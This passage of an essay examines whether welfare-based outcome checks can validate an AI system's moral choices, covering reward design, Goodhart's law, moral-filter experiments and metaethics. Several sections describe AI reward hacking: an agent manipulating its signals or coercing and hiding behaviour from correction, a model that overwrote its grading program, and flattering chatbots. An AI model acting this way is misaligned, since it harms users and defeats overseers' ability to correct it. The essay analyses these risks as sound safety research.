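A forecast can be corrected by comparing it with the observed welfare measure, but that measure can go wrong too. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Denton and colleagues recount that companies that had found clicks a poor guide for their recommendation systems often switched to long-term measures, such as whether people kept coming back, but someone may keep coming back because of an addiction.

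Life satisfaction is a better measure of welfare than clicks, but a system could still raise the score without making anyone's life better. For example, it could have a home visitor sit beside a pensioner who is filling in the questionnaire, and the pensioner might rate her life a point higher out of politeness.

This problem is central to a dispute over a proposal by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to "prejudgement", in which an expert rates advice without seeing its effects, because a system trained that way can't discover strategies the expert underrates. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the world such as exam results, heart rate or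 a user's report of how much a headache hurts.

The user would guide the choice of signals. For example, if someone asked for help getting fit, a neural network could combine measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps into a single reward. During training, the user would report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combined the measurements. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, in which the system pursues the measured signals and the user's feedback corrects the choice of signals. They suggest that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning this way.

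Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the motivations of such systems, replied that the plan would fail for powerful agents. An agent with this reward gains from anything that improves the signal. It could manipulate the signal directly, for instance by getting a doctor to prescribe beta blockers, which lower the heart rate even of someone who never exercises. It could also change the person's behavior. Byrnes's own example is an agent capable enough to force its user to exercise under threat, which would raise the step count. If the programmers penalized signs of distress, the agent would have a reason to suppress those signs.

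Byrnes does not think adjusting the mix helps. If every combination of a hundred signals leads to dangerous behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough, a better way of choosing between combinations won't make the agent safe. He also expects correction to stop working at some point. Developers can fix a badly behaved program as long as it doesn't anticipate the fix, but an agent that plans well would treat correction as an obstacle and might hide its behaviour.

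Silver and Sutton had already given part of an answer in their essay. They say developers could often correct a misaligned reward gradually, through trial and error, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming the system. For example, an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward once people showed concern, well before it had used up the Earth's resources. They also note that learning from the physical world takes time, which may slow progress. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

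This answer works when users notice a problem and can still do something about it. Anderson and colleagues mention one such case, in which OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. The answer is weaker when users don't notice. In the study with 200 shoppers, satisfaction ratings distinguished the misleading chatbot from the helpful one only after people knew the outcome. The earlier ratings would have corrected nothing if used as the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme. The scheme therefore needs feedback given after users know the outcome, though even that would not have revealed the problem in the dishwasher case.

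It would also miss some changes in the person. Suppose the friend dreams of becoming a novelist, and over several months an AI adviser persuades her that this is childish. Two years later she is more satisfied with her life and grateful for the advice. Perhaps she has become wiser, or the adviser has talked her out of what she most wanted because contented people give higher scores. She would give the same rating either way. Research on today's flattering chatbots suggests that this worry is realistic. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that these chatbots can make people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship, even while the conversations feel good.

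Anderson and colleagues would deal with this by letting people choose a chatbot's role, such as a coach who challenges them, and overrule the chatbot whenever they like. That matters morally, since there is nothing sinister about a coach whom someone hired to change her mind, but people can only overrule an influence they notice.

Byrnes's objection has limits too. He argues from examples and doesn't prove that every reward built from measured signals is dangerous. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found it. His worst cases need an agent that can act freely over long periods. A system that only chooses between home visits and cheaper buses can't tamper with the pensioners' questionnaires, and a city can have independent interviewers collect the answers. But a system restricted in this way can't propose anything better than visits or buses, and the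 reason for learning from experience was to find better strategies than people already know.

However, a system can cheat in simpler ways without being a brilliant planner. The model in Gupta and Joshi's survey that overwrote its own grading program did so because it was able to. A developer who trains on observed welfare should therefore assume that a system will find any easy way to influence the measurement, and should keep the welfare survey out of its reach.

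Using predicted welfare as the reward doesn't avoid the problem. If the world model forecasts the pensioner's survey answers and correctly predicts that a visitor's presence will raise them, the visitor will earn reward for staying in the room. A developer could instead ask the model to forecast how well the pensioner's life is really going, but then no survey could fully check the forecast.

### Harm to people outside the measure

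A reward based on the user's welfare also leaves out everyone else, such as the friend's worried partner, unless developers add a penalty for harm to others. The MACHIAVELLI text games of 2023 were an early test of such a penalty. Players earn points for reaching their goals, and they can often reach them faster by lying, stealing or killing.

Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only to score points tended to do more harm than players who chose at random. The researchers then had another language model flag harmful actions and made those actions less attractive to the agent. This reduced the harm, but the agent also scored fewer points. In its simplest form, such a reward is

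reward = points − λ × harm to others

Suppose stealing medicine earns 10 points and does 4 units of harm. With λ at 2, the theft still has a net reward of 2 points, so the agent learns to steal. The net reward falls to −2 if λ is 3. The game doesn't determine the right value of λ. When both terms are measured in life satisfaction, a utilitarian would set λ to 1. Whatever the value of λ, a large enough gain can outweigh any harm, which people who believe in side constraints would reject.

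The games are also much easier to score than life. Their scenes were all written in advance, GPT-4 labelled the harm in each one before anyone played, and the agent can't change the labels. But a label can cover only harm that appears in the text. If a theft ruins a shopkeeper but no scene shows him losing his shop, the agent isn't penalised for that loss. Similarly, a city that surveys only its pensioners would miss harm to their families and neighbours.

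## Keeping the moral considerations that welfare leaves out

Even a welfare score that counted everyone, used perfect forecasts and looked centuries ahead would give the highest rating to some choices that many people think are wrong. Philosophers use these choices as objections to act consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as judging each individual act by whether it has the best consequences.

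### Three choices that pass the check

A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and one healthy patient whose organs could save them all. If the surgeon kills the healthy patient and nobody finds out, one person dies instead of five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* uses this case, known as Transplant, to illustrate the complaint that consequentialism permits too much.

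Suppose a dying man asks his friend to give his savings to his old rowing club, and the friend promises. Nobody else hears the promise. After the funeral, the friend could instead spend the money on home visits to lonely pensioners, which would help them far more than a new boat would help the rowers.

Finally, a police chief expects a riot that will kill 500 people unless a court convicts someone of a notorious murder. The murderer has disappeared, but the chief could frame an innocent man, whom the state would then execute.

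| Choice | Net gain | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one patient to save five | 4 lives | The patient's right not to be killed |
| Break the promise | The pensioners' gain minus the rowers' | The duty to keep a promise |
| Frame an innocent man | 499 lives | Desert, since he did nothing to deserve punishment |

Welfare totals also leave out considerations such as fairness and intention. If two pensioners are equally lonely but one is easier to cheer up, giving her every visit produces the highest total, although the other has an equal claim. The total also doesn't reflect whether a doctor gives a dying patient morphine to relieve his pain, knowing that it could shorten his life, or gives the same dose to inherit his house. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether attacking someone is worse in itself than harming her as a side effect, or whether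 attacks only seem worse because they are much more likely to do harm.

Welfare also leaves out special ties. Most people think a father may save his own child before two strangers, but consequentialism seems to leave no room for partiality towards family and friends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A better welfare measure would not fix this. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia entry, explains that rights and duties are agent-centred, while consequentialism ranks outcomes the same way for everyone. The surgeon has a duty not to kill, which is different from a duty to minimise deaths.

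### What consequentialists reply

One reply is that the cases leave out side effects. Real surgeons get caught, and patients who hear about it stay away from hospitals. Someone would probably discover the police chief's fraud, and the riot that followed might be worse. An outcome check that covered enough people and enough years would then reject both choices.

This is a good reply for most real cases, but it makes the wrongness of killing the patient depend on how other people react. It also does little to explain why the promise should be kept, since the only person who could object is dead.

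Consequentialists can also accept the verdicts and argue that our intuitions mislead us. They say we learned to be horrified by killing in a world where it is nearly always disastrous, and we can't stop feeling that horror just because a thought experiment rules out side effects. The blog post *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013) discusses a version of Transplant by the philosopher Julian Savulescu that is meant to avoid this problem. An epidemic leaves people unconscious, and only one in six will recover. Doctors can identify a patient who would recover and extract enough antibodies from his blood to save five others, but the extraction kills him.

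If you chose a policy before falling ill, your chance of surviving would be one in six without extraction and five in six with it. According to the post, extraction is intuitively right, and many readers would presumably agree.

Epidemic weakens the claim that we may never kill one person to save five. But everyone in it has the same reason to accept the policy in advance, while the healthy patient in Transplant may have had no such reason. Someone who believes in rights could say Epidemic shows that what people would agree to matters, which a count of survivors also leaves out.

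### Removing forbidden options first

Developers who want to respect rights could rule out any option that violates them and then compare the rest by welfare. This treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what may be done to someone even when it would produce more welfare.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested an early filter of this kind on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading the games' source code, marking morally significant events and rating their severity from 1 to 3. Theft, for example, was a 2 and murder a 3. The games often rewarded immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs.

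The researchers kept the students' marks for evaluation. The filter itself, which they called an artificial conscience, was a language model trained on human-labelled questions about everyday morality from the ETHICS benchmark. It gave each action an immorality score, and the agent then chose by

adjusted value = expected game reward − 10 if the immorality score is above a threshold

A penalty of 10 was large enough to work as a ban in these games. The researchers also tried two other filters. One used the students' marks directly, and the other used the ETHICS model of how pleasant a situation is. This last filter is the closest of the three to a welfare check.

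| Filter | Immorality towards others | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Everyday morality | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Pleasantness | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The everyday-morality filter cut immorality, the total severity of the agent's harmful acts in a session, by 39% with almost no loss of points. The pleasantness filter allowed more wrongdoing overall but less of the most serious kind (0.040, compared with 0.054 for the everyday-morality filter). That may be because murder makes a situation much more unpleasant than petty theft does, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

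The filters' small effect on performance is less impressive than it looks, because on average the agents completed under 4% of a game. The expert walkthroughs avoided most unnecessary wrongdoing and still had an average immorality of 14.12 by the end. A strong player with a strict filter might therefore be unable to finish some of the games.

The students marked an action as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even if something more important could outweigh that aspect. The filter that used their marks turned these judgments into near-absolute bans. A ban on lying without exceptions would stop an AI system from lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding.

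Filters also have to deal with risk. Every bus service will eventually kill someone, so a filter that removes any option with a chance of causing a death would remove cheaper buses. If the filter instead allows any act with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, each bus journey might pass, even though ten million journeys would probably kill several people. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of problem for absolute moral rules in 2006.

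Measuring outcomes cannot settle which options the filter should exclude. Jiminy Cricket used human labels for this, and welfare data could not have replaced them, because the filter is meant to exclude some options that score well on welfare. A working filter also prevents the system from trying the excluded options, so nobody learns what their effects would have been.

### Putting a price on violations

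A penalty like the one in the MACHIAVELLI games is more flexible than a ban. Applied to rights, with a weight w on each violation, it gives:

score = lives saved − lives lost − w × number of violations

For Transplant, the score is 5 − 1 − w, so w must exceed 4 to stop the surgeon. For the riot, it is 500 − 1 − w, so w must exceed 499 to stop the police chief. If a developer sets w to 10, the system will refuse to kill the patient but will frame the innocent man. If the developer sets w to 500, the system will still frame him if the riot is expected to be slightly larger.

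Many people who believe in rights think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, perhaps when a whole city would otherwise die. But we can't learn how many lives are enough by observing outcomes. Counting every death in a thousand riots would not show whether 10 lives outweigh an innocent man's right or whether it takes 10,000.

A system with an infinite penalty for punishing the innocent would recommend closing the courts, because any court that convicts people will sometimes convict an innocent person. To avoid this, the developer would have to define a violation as knowingly punishing an innocent person, and the system would then need to identify what people know and intend.

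Finite penalties fail in another way when violations are uncertain. With w at 500, a one-in-1,000 chance of a violation adds an expected penalty of only half a life, so the system would accept that risk to save one person, while someone who gives rights strict priority would not. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more general limit in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A single ordinary reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking amounts to a fixed weighted sum of those objectives.

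That excludes strict priority, which ranks policies by how few violations they cause and uses welfare only to break ties. It also excludes the instruction to maximise welfare as long as respect for rights stays above some threshold. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

The result is limited, because each policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way has some reward that makes it the best. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking of policies more important because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They also describe specialised algorithms that handle strict priority without reducing it to one number. Developers can therefore train systems to put rights first, but they have to specify that priority explicitly.

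### Counting violations as bad outcomes

Some philosophers would count the violation as part of the outcome. On this approach, called consequentialising, the result of Transplant is that five people live, one dies and a surgeon has murdered his patient. If the murder is bad enough, the surgeon produces the best outcome by letting the five die.

If a ranking of outcomes counts murder as bad, it must also settle whether it matters who commits the murder. Suppose a surgeon can stop five other surgeons from each killing a patient only by killing one of his own. If every murder is equally bad, he should kill. Nozick called a view like this a "utilitarianism of rights" and contrasted it with side constraints, which would forbid him to kill. For a ranking of outcomes to forbid it too, his ranking has to treat a murder he commits as worse than murders other people commit. Even that may not be enough,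 since the ranking could still favor killing one patient today to stop himself from killing five next week.

Defenders such as the philosopher Douglas Portmore accept rankings that differ from person to person. This lets them condemn the surgeon and keep the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome. *Varieties of Consequentialism* reports that consequentialists disagree about whether there is one ranking for everyone. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that a view with a different ranking for each agent isn't consequentialism, and that some moral theories don't fit any ranking. For example, a theory might hold that every option in a tragic dilemma is wrong, but a ranking would still put one of them at the top, which would make it right.

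Consequentialising doesn't help an outcome check, whichever side of this debate is right. We first decide that the surgeon must not kill, then count the murder as bad enough to give that answer. We are therefore choosing w again, and we couldn't measure it by surveying the survivors.

A further problem is that rights, promises and desert often depend on the past. Sending money to the rowing club has the same effects whether or not someone promised to send it. The standard reward in reinforcement learning, called a Markov reward, depends on the current situation and action but not on how the situation came about. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

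One of their examples has the same structure as the following fairness problem. A visitor can see either Ada or Ben on Monday, and either of them on Tuesday. The fair plans are the two that give each person one visit. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for visiting Ada and Ben on Monday, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards on Tuesday.

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Ada, then Ben (fair) | a₁ + b₂ |
| Ben, then Ada (fair) | b₁ + a₂ |
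| Ada twice (unfair) | a₁ + a₂ |
| Ben twice (unfair) | b₁ + b₂ |

The two fair plans' scores add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unfair plans' scores. If each fair plan scores 10, the unfair plans must score 20 together, so at least one scores 10 or more. Therefore no choice of the four numbers makes both fair plans score higher than both unfair ones.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments and, under nearly all the conditions they tried, found some sets that no reward could express. They also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward for a task or showing that none exists.

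The case of Ada and Ben is easy to fix by including who got Monday's visit in the description of Tuesday's situation, so that the reward can depend on it. A developer could record promises, debts and past crimes in the same way. But someone has to decide which facts about the past matter morally, and the complete history of a real choice is far too long to include. Better records also wouldn't remove the obstacle to strict priority that Skalse and Abate found.

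### Testing rules instead of acts

I think the best consequentialist answer is to test rules rather than single acts. As *Varieties of Consequentialism* explains, rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the set of rules with the best outcome. On this view, an outcome check should predict the effects of allowing surgeons in general to kill one patient to save five.

Suppose a country's hospitals would carry out ten such operations a year, for a net gain of 40 lives. Rumours spread, and 1% of the 200,000 people who need hospital treatment stay at home. If 3% of those people die as a result, that adds 60 deaths, so the policy causes a net loss of 20 lives and fails the check. These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by measuring trust in hospitals and deaths from untreated illness.

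This approach suits AI systems particularly well. A chatbot that advises millions of people follows a policy even if nobody has written it down, and people will change their behavior as they learn about it. Rules also protect against forecasting errors. A system that looks for exceptions where breaking a promise would increase wellbeing will tend to find cases where the forecast is too optimistic, for the same reason that the option that looks best out of a hundred is usually overrated.

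However, forecasting errors alone won't justify every rule. Suppose each riot would kill 500 people, and the police frame someone whenever they expect a riot. Even if they are right only once in 500 times, the policy saves one person for each person framed. The case against it has to rest mainly on other effects, such as the loss of trust in the courts.

The verdict also depends on which rules we compare. "Never kill a patient" may do better than "kill one patient whenever it saves five", but "kill one patient when it saves five and nobody will ever know" might do better than both. If we keep adding exceptions like this, the rules end up recommending the same acts as act consequentialism. Defenders of rule consequentialism answer that people can't follow such rules reliably, and that patients would be afraid if they knew doctors had learned them. Both claims can be tested, but the first might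 be weaker for an AI system that follows rules more reliably than people do.

Even a rule that passes every test may pass for the wrong reason. If patients did not mind secret killings, a rule consequentialist would have to reconsider the surgeon's case, while someone who believes in rights would say that the patients' indifference is irrelevant.

### What people learn from outcomes

People may already use outcomes to decide when to follow moral rules. Maier, Cheung and Lieder tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants (*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, 2025). Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and the other broke it for an apparently greater benefit. After each choice, participants read what happened.

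The researchers had written the endings in advance. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, following the rule always turned out well and weighing costs and benefits always turned out badly. For the others, it was the reverse. In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option changed as follows:

| Which choice turned out well | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
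| Weighing costs and benefits | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following the rule | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The lesson also affected people's general moral attitudes. Those who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed were more willing to endorse harming some people for the greater good. In the second experiment, they gave slightly more of a £200 donation to a charity that supports deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research (£97.70 against £86.73). The effect on donations was weak, and it did not appear across all participants in the third experiment. In the fourth, it appeared about two hours later, in what people believed was an unrelated study, but it was tested only among those who had learned a general strategy.

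Maier and colleagues found that people learned about a general strategy more easily when cost–benefit reasoning worked than when following rules worked. In the second experiment, their models classified 89% of the first group as learning about a general strategy, compared with 28% of the second. They suggest this is because cost–benefit reasoning is one strategy, while the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. Learning that honesty leads to good outcomes teaches someone little about keeping promises. If the same is true of AI systems, a system trained on outcomes may learn cost–benefit reasoning more quickly than it learns to respect rules, even where the rules work better.

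The experiments show that people learn from outcomes, but they don't show that the lessons people learn are correct. Participants learned whichever lesson the researchers had built into the outcomes, and Maier and colleagues say they don't know which approach works better in real life. In another study, *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, people learned arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people even learn whose welfare to consider by seeing which choices are rewarded, and simulates this in markets that reward cooperation with strangers and in settings that don't. If a learner adapts this readily to feedback, the feedback needs to be correct.

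### How language models reason now

Language models give reasons based on both duties and consequences before anyone trains them on welfare. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about whom to save when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types. The models relied more on duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more on consequences when they chose first and explained afterwards.

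More capable models cited consequences more often when the groups differed in size, and duties more often when the groups were equal. That seems sensible, since counting lives doesn't help in choosing between groups of the same size. But the results depend on how the researchers classified the reasons. They counted saving the vulnerable as a duty, although a prioritarian might save the vulnerable because of the consequences. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may reason differently.

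If a model gives different kinds of reasons before and after choosing, its stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced the choice. Rewarding the model for mentioning rights may therefore make it mention them more often without changing its choices.

### Training without choosing one theory

Developers who can't decide between welfare and duty could give some weight to each. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assign each moral theory a credence, or degree of belief, and train an agent to compromise between them. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will hit a crowd unless the agent pushes a large man into its path or diverts it towards two other people. With ten people in the crowd, the theories score the options like this:

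| Option | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Combined score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | +0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

If we have equal credence in both theories and average their original scores, diverting the trolley scores highest. But the duty-based theory doesn't determine whether pushing the man scores −4 or −40. If we multiply all the duty-based scores by ten, doing nothing scores highest, so averaging runs into the same problem as choosing w.

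Ecoffet and Lehman's solution, variance voting, puts the theories on a common scale. For a single decision, it subtracts each theory's average score from its scores and divides the results by their standard deviation. The last column of the table shows that diverting the trolley then wins as a compromise. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten no longer changes the outcome.

However, an option that nobody would choose can now change the decision. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and can divert a trolley from five people towards one. Under variance voting, it diverts the trolley. Suppose it could also press a button that would harm 300 people, which is by far the worst option under both theories (−300 and −10). Rescaling the utilitarian scores then shrinks the difference between harming one person and harming five almost to nothing, and the agent lets the trolley hit the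 five.

Ecoffet and Lehman also tried giving each theory a budget of votes. The button didn't affect that method, but with only one decision to make, the theory with the higher credence always prevailed, however little was at stake for it. They cite a theorem in voting theory implying that no method of this kind can have every desirable property. They also assume that the designer or a survey of stakeholders sets the credences. Outcomes can't determine the credences, because a utilitarian and a defender of rights can agree about everything that happened in Transplant.

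In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) has a simulated robot learn an order of priority between duties instead of numerical weights. The robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them. It learns rules that link facts to duties, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them", and uses the order of priority when duties conflict. A moral judge teaches it by pointing out reasons it has missed. A method called shielding can then block forbidden actions, while the robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out rescues.

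This makes the robot's decisions easier to inspect than a single score would, since anyone can see which duty it put first. In the experiments, though, the judge was another program with fixed rules. Dargasz also discusses a possible weakness of the approach, which is that it neglects consequences and their probabilities. If the judge ranks rescue above not pushing people, the robot may push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Dargasz suggests this is arguably sound moral reasoning, but someone who thinks the person on the bridge has a right not to be pushed would want a different judge.

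## Judging what a passed check shows about morality

Imagine that the friend who promised a dying man's savings to a rowing club asks an AI system what to do with the money. The system recommends home visits for lonely pensioners and forecasts that each will gain 0.3 points of life satisfaction, far more in total than the rowers would gain from a new boat. He follows the advice and the forecast comes true, so the system has passed its outcome check. To conclude that he did the right thing, we need an argument like this:

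1. Spending the money on home visits raised welfare more than any other option would have.
2. The option that raises welfare most is right.
3. Therefore, spending the money on home visits was right.

Passing the check supports only the claim about welfare, and only for the chosen options, measure and time horizon. It does not support the bridging premise that the right option is the one that raises welfare most.

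If we are 60% confident in each of the two premises and treat them as independent, the probability that both are true is 36%. A good trial might raise our confidence in the welfare claim to 95%, and the probability that both are true to 57%. But surveying more pensioners can't raise that probability above 60%, which is our confidence in the bridging premise. The friend might still have done the right thing for a reason this argument doesn't cover.

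Perhaps the result could also make the bridging premise more credible. A reader commenting on an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, claims that ethics advances as physics does, because evidence can change the probability even of claims that nobody can verify. Bayes' rule states when this happens:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the premise is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

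A utilitarian and someone who firmly believes in keeping promises could both have forecast the gain of 0.3 points. If the result was equally likely whether the bridging premise is true or false, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Anyone who thinks the survey supports the premise has to explain why the pensioners' answers would probably have been different if it were false.

### Moral facts as natural facts

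Naturalists about ethics have the best chance of explaining this, because they think moral facts are natural facts, which we can learn about through experience and science. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton begins with what is good for one person. The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells his example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist choosing between milk and water. Milk would make Lonnie feel worse and water would make him feel better, whatever he believes or wants, and he can learn this by trying both.

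*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) summarises Railton's account before criticising it. On this account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want it. Railton identifies what is morally right with what is rational from a social point of view, which counts everyone's interests equally. He argues that facts about what is right can help explain what people believe and do. For example, a society that ignores some people's interests tends to make them discontented, and their discontent creates pressure to change its rules.

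If Railton is right, an outcome check that measures the right thing can be evidence about rightness, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. Life satisfaction may be the wrong thing to measure, because the pensioner who befriended the chatbot Ruth could rate her life highly and still lack what a fully informed version of her would want.

In *How to be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd also thinks we can study goodness much as scientists study the world. He thinks goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship and autonomy, and that tend to support one another. We can learn more about the cluster from experience, as zoologists learned more about what makes an animal a tiger. A single rating might miss part of the cluster. For example, if the visits made pensioners happier but left them unable to manage alone, a satisfaction rating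 would miss their loss of autonomy.

Boyd holds that observation plays the same role in ethics as in science. But observation in science depends on background theory. A thermometer is useful because our theory of how it works is roughly correct. Similarly, we can learn about goodness from a wellbeing survey only if the moral theory behind it is roughly correct. Developers who start from a badly mistaken theory may misread every result.

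Critics object that moral facts add nothing to these explanations. If people riot because a government ignored their interests, their anger already explains the riot, and saying that the government acted wrongly doesn't help us predict anything else. Naturalists can reply that the wrongness consists in ignoring people's interests, so the explanation already includes it, just as explaining a burn by the motion of molecules already includes the heat.

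That reply is reasonable, but physicists had evidence that heat is the motion of molecules, and that motion explained what they already knew about heat. Naturalists similarly have to show that raising welfare explains what we already believe about right and wrong. This explanation seems to fail in cases like Transplant, in which a surgeon kills one patient to save five. Naturalism therefore allows for evidence about the bridging premise, but much of that evidence consists of moral judgments, which welfare surveys don't collect.

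### Moore's open question

Non-naturalists think that moral facts exist but are not natural facts. G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument for this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone can know that an experience is pleasant, understand the words, and still wonder whether it is good, whereas anyone who asks whether a bachelor is married has not understood the word "bachelor". Moore thought the question of whether something is good would remain open in this way for any natural property, and inferred that goodness is not a natural property.

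Moore nevertheless accepted part of the bridging premise, which says that the right option is the one that produces the most good and that welfare is the only good. In 1903 Moore thought the claim about rightness was true by definition, but he rejected the claim about welfare because he also valued things such as beauty. His own test counts against his definition of rightness, because we can agree that breaking the promise produced the most good and still sensibly ask whether it was right.

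Naturalists reply that a question can be open even when two words refer to the same thing. Before chemists analysed water, people could sensibly ask whether it was H₂O, even though it was. This is a good reply to Moore's original argument because it shows that a difference in meaning between two words doesn't prove that they refer to different things.

In the 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons questioned the comparison with water. They imagined a planet whose inhabitants use "right" to guide their conduct, as we do, but apply it according to duties, while we apply it according to consequences. If "right" worked like "water", the two groups would be talking about different things. But if someone from that planet said the friend was wrong to break his promise, most of us would think they were disagreeing with us. This suggests that "right" does not get its meaning from whichever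 property people's use of it follows.

For non-naturalists, then, the bridging premise needs support from moral reflection about whether it is plausible in itself and how well it fits our judgments about particular cases. A long run of passed checks would show only that the system can apply a theory competently, just as an accountant who always calculates a tax correctly shows that she knows the tax code well, but not that the tax is fair.

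### A premise that people choose

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in. Many think that someone who accepts the bridging premise is expressing a commitment, such as to favour whatever makes people's lives go better. Others, called error theorists, think that all claims about what is right are false, though they may still decide to promote welfare.

Anti-realists can hold their commitments as firmly as anyone. According to *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986), realists and anti-realists differ surprisingly little in the particular moral claims they accept, and both can say that the Nazis were really bad.

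On this view, a passed check shows that the system is doing what its developers decided it should do. Critics can still ask who gave the developers the authority to decide for everyone the system advises, and whether the developers would keep their commitment if they saw its results. Outcome data can help answer the second question. For example, a city that makes its residents as satisfied as it can may decide that the added satisfaction wasn't worth what it gave up.

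Developers can't rely on specialists to settle whether moral realism or anti-realism is correct. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of the philosophers who study these questions accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

### Mill's breakdown as an experiment

James Mill educated his son, John Stuart, according to the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure was the only good and that pleasures differed in amount but not in kind. John Stuart describes in his *Autobiography* the autumn of 1826, when he was 20 and devoted to reforming the world. He asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realized that he would not.

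Mill lost interest in nearly everything and doubted that he could bear more than a year of it. After about six months, a sad passage in a French memoir moved him to tears, and he began to recover. He first read Wordsworth's poems in 1828, and they helped him further.

*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats Mill's life as an experiment that provided evidence against Bentham's account of the good. Anderson proposes that a conception of the good should give a person a way of understanding himself that he finds compelling, and should explain and resolve his crisis (quoted in Schliesser, 2024, *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*). Bentham's account did neither for Mill, who later argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

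By Bentham's own standard, an upbringing that makes a young man miserable is a bad one, so Mill's misery is evidence against James Mill's methods of education rather than against hedonism. Mill likewise insisted that he had never doubted that happiness was "the test of all rules of conduct", but he concluded that people find it only by aiming at something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that he never renounced utilitarianism, though the crisis changed how he interpreted it.

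The "No!" that began the crisis was Mill's forecast of how he would feel if the reforms happened. None of them had, so it was not an outcome either. The real objection to Bentham is Mill's later view that some pleasures are more valuable than others of the same size. A survey could have recorded how much Mill enjoyed Wordsworth, but not whether that pleasure was more valuable than an equal amount of pleasure from a parlour game.

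So the evidence against Bentham's account was a judgment about an outcome. It still deserves some weight, because Mill had lived by the theory and could judge it better than someone who had only read about it. But others have interpreted his crisis differently. The editorial matter in *Mill on Ethics & Religion* suggests the crisis showed him that utilitarianism provided no source of obligation, while The Victorian Web attributes it partly to a struggle with his father. With one subject and no control group, we can't tell which interpretation is right.

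Robert Owen, who owned the Scottish cotton-mill village of New Lanark, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. According to Schliesser, Owen ran the village on broadly Benthamite principles and taught them to the villagers' children from an early age. He wanted a more orderly and productive population, made large profits, and declared that the experiment had shown his principles to be universal. Unlike Mill, who judged Benthamism by its effect on his own mind, Owen judged it mostly by how other people behaved.

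Who judges the results therefore matters. Elizabeth Anderson argues in her later lecture *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral biases if everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Her main case is the abolition of slavery. After emancipation in Jamaica, sugar exports fell, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. A planter could call this outcome a failure while a freed worker who accepted the same figures called it a success.

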